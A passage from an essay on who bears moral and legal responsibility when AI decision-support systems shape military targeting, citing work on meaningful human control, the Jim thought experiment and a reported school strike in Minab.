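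Whoever set the filter may share the blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a thought experiment in which a captain tells a man called Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot, and threatens to shoot them all if he refuses. Responsibility for the death traces to the captain, who created the choice. If a filter leaves only targets near civilians, the commander can still decline them all. He is under less coercion than Jim, so he has less of an excuse.

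Different kinds of legal responsibility also require different amounts of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that strict liability may require only a simple causal link, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A court could therefore find that no individual committed a crime in striking C. If the attack was unlawful, the state would still be responsible, because under international law a state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces.

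Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, reject the view that decision-support systems are harmless because a human makes the final decision. Drawing on reports of Israel's use of such systems since October 2023, they argue that software now helps identify, select and nominate targets, and that this can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. They are concerned with the whole process of taking precautions. If staff have relied on software to settle what the target is, which alternatives to drop and how many casualties to expect, the commander's approval comes after most of the judgments that the law requires people to make.

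*The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) argues that relying too heavily on computational models may displace the qualitative judgment that a lawful proportionality assessment needs, and may make civilian harm seem normal. A commander who only checks that C's eight expected casualties are below a limit hasn't made that judgment.

A headquarters could respond by making the commander sign a statement accepting full responsibility. An investigator would then know whom to question, but the commander would still not have the missing file on D or the time to read it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people responsible without the relevant control can be unfair and hard to enforce in court. The signed statement could also protect the people who designed the queue, approved the filter or set the pace of the strikes.

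*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports that the bombing of the school in Minab killed at least 157 people, including 120 schoolchildren, and that the US Department of Defense had issued no official statement four and a half months later. The preliminary finding described earlier points to an outdated record of the building, so the people who maintained the database, relied on it or approved the strike could all bear some responsibility. Outsiders can't divide that responsibility without records of what each person saw, what they could have checked and how long they had.
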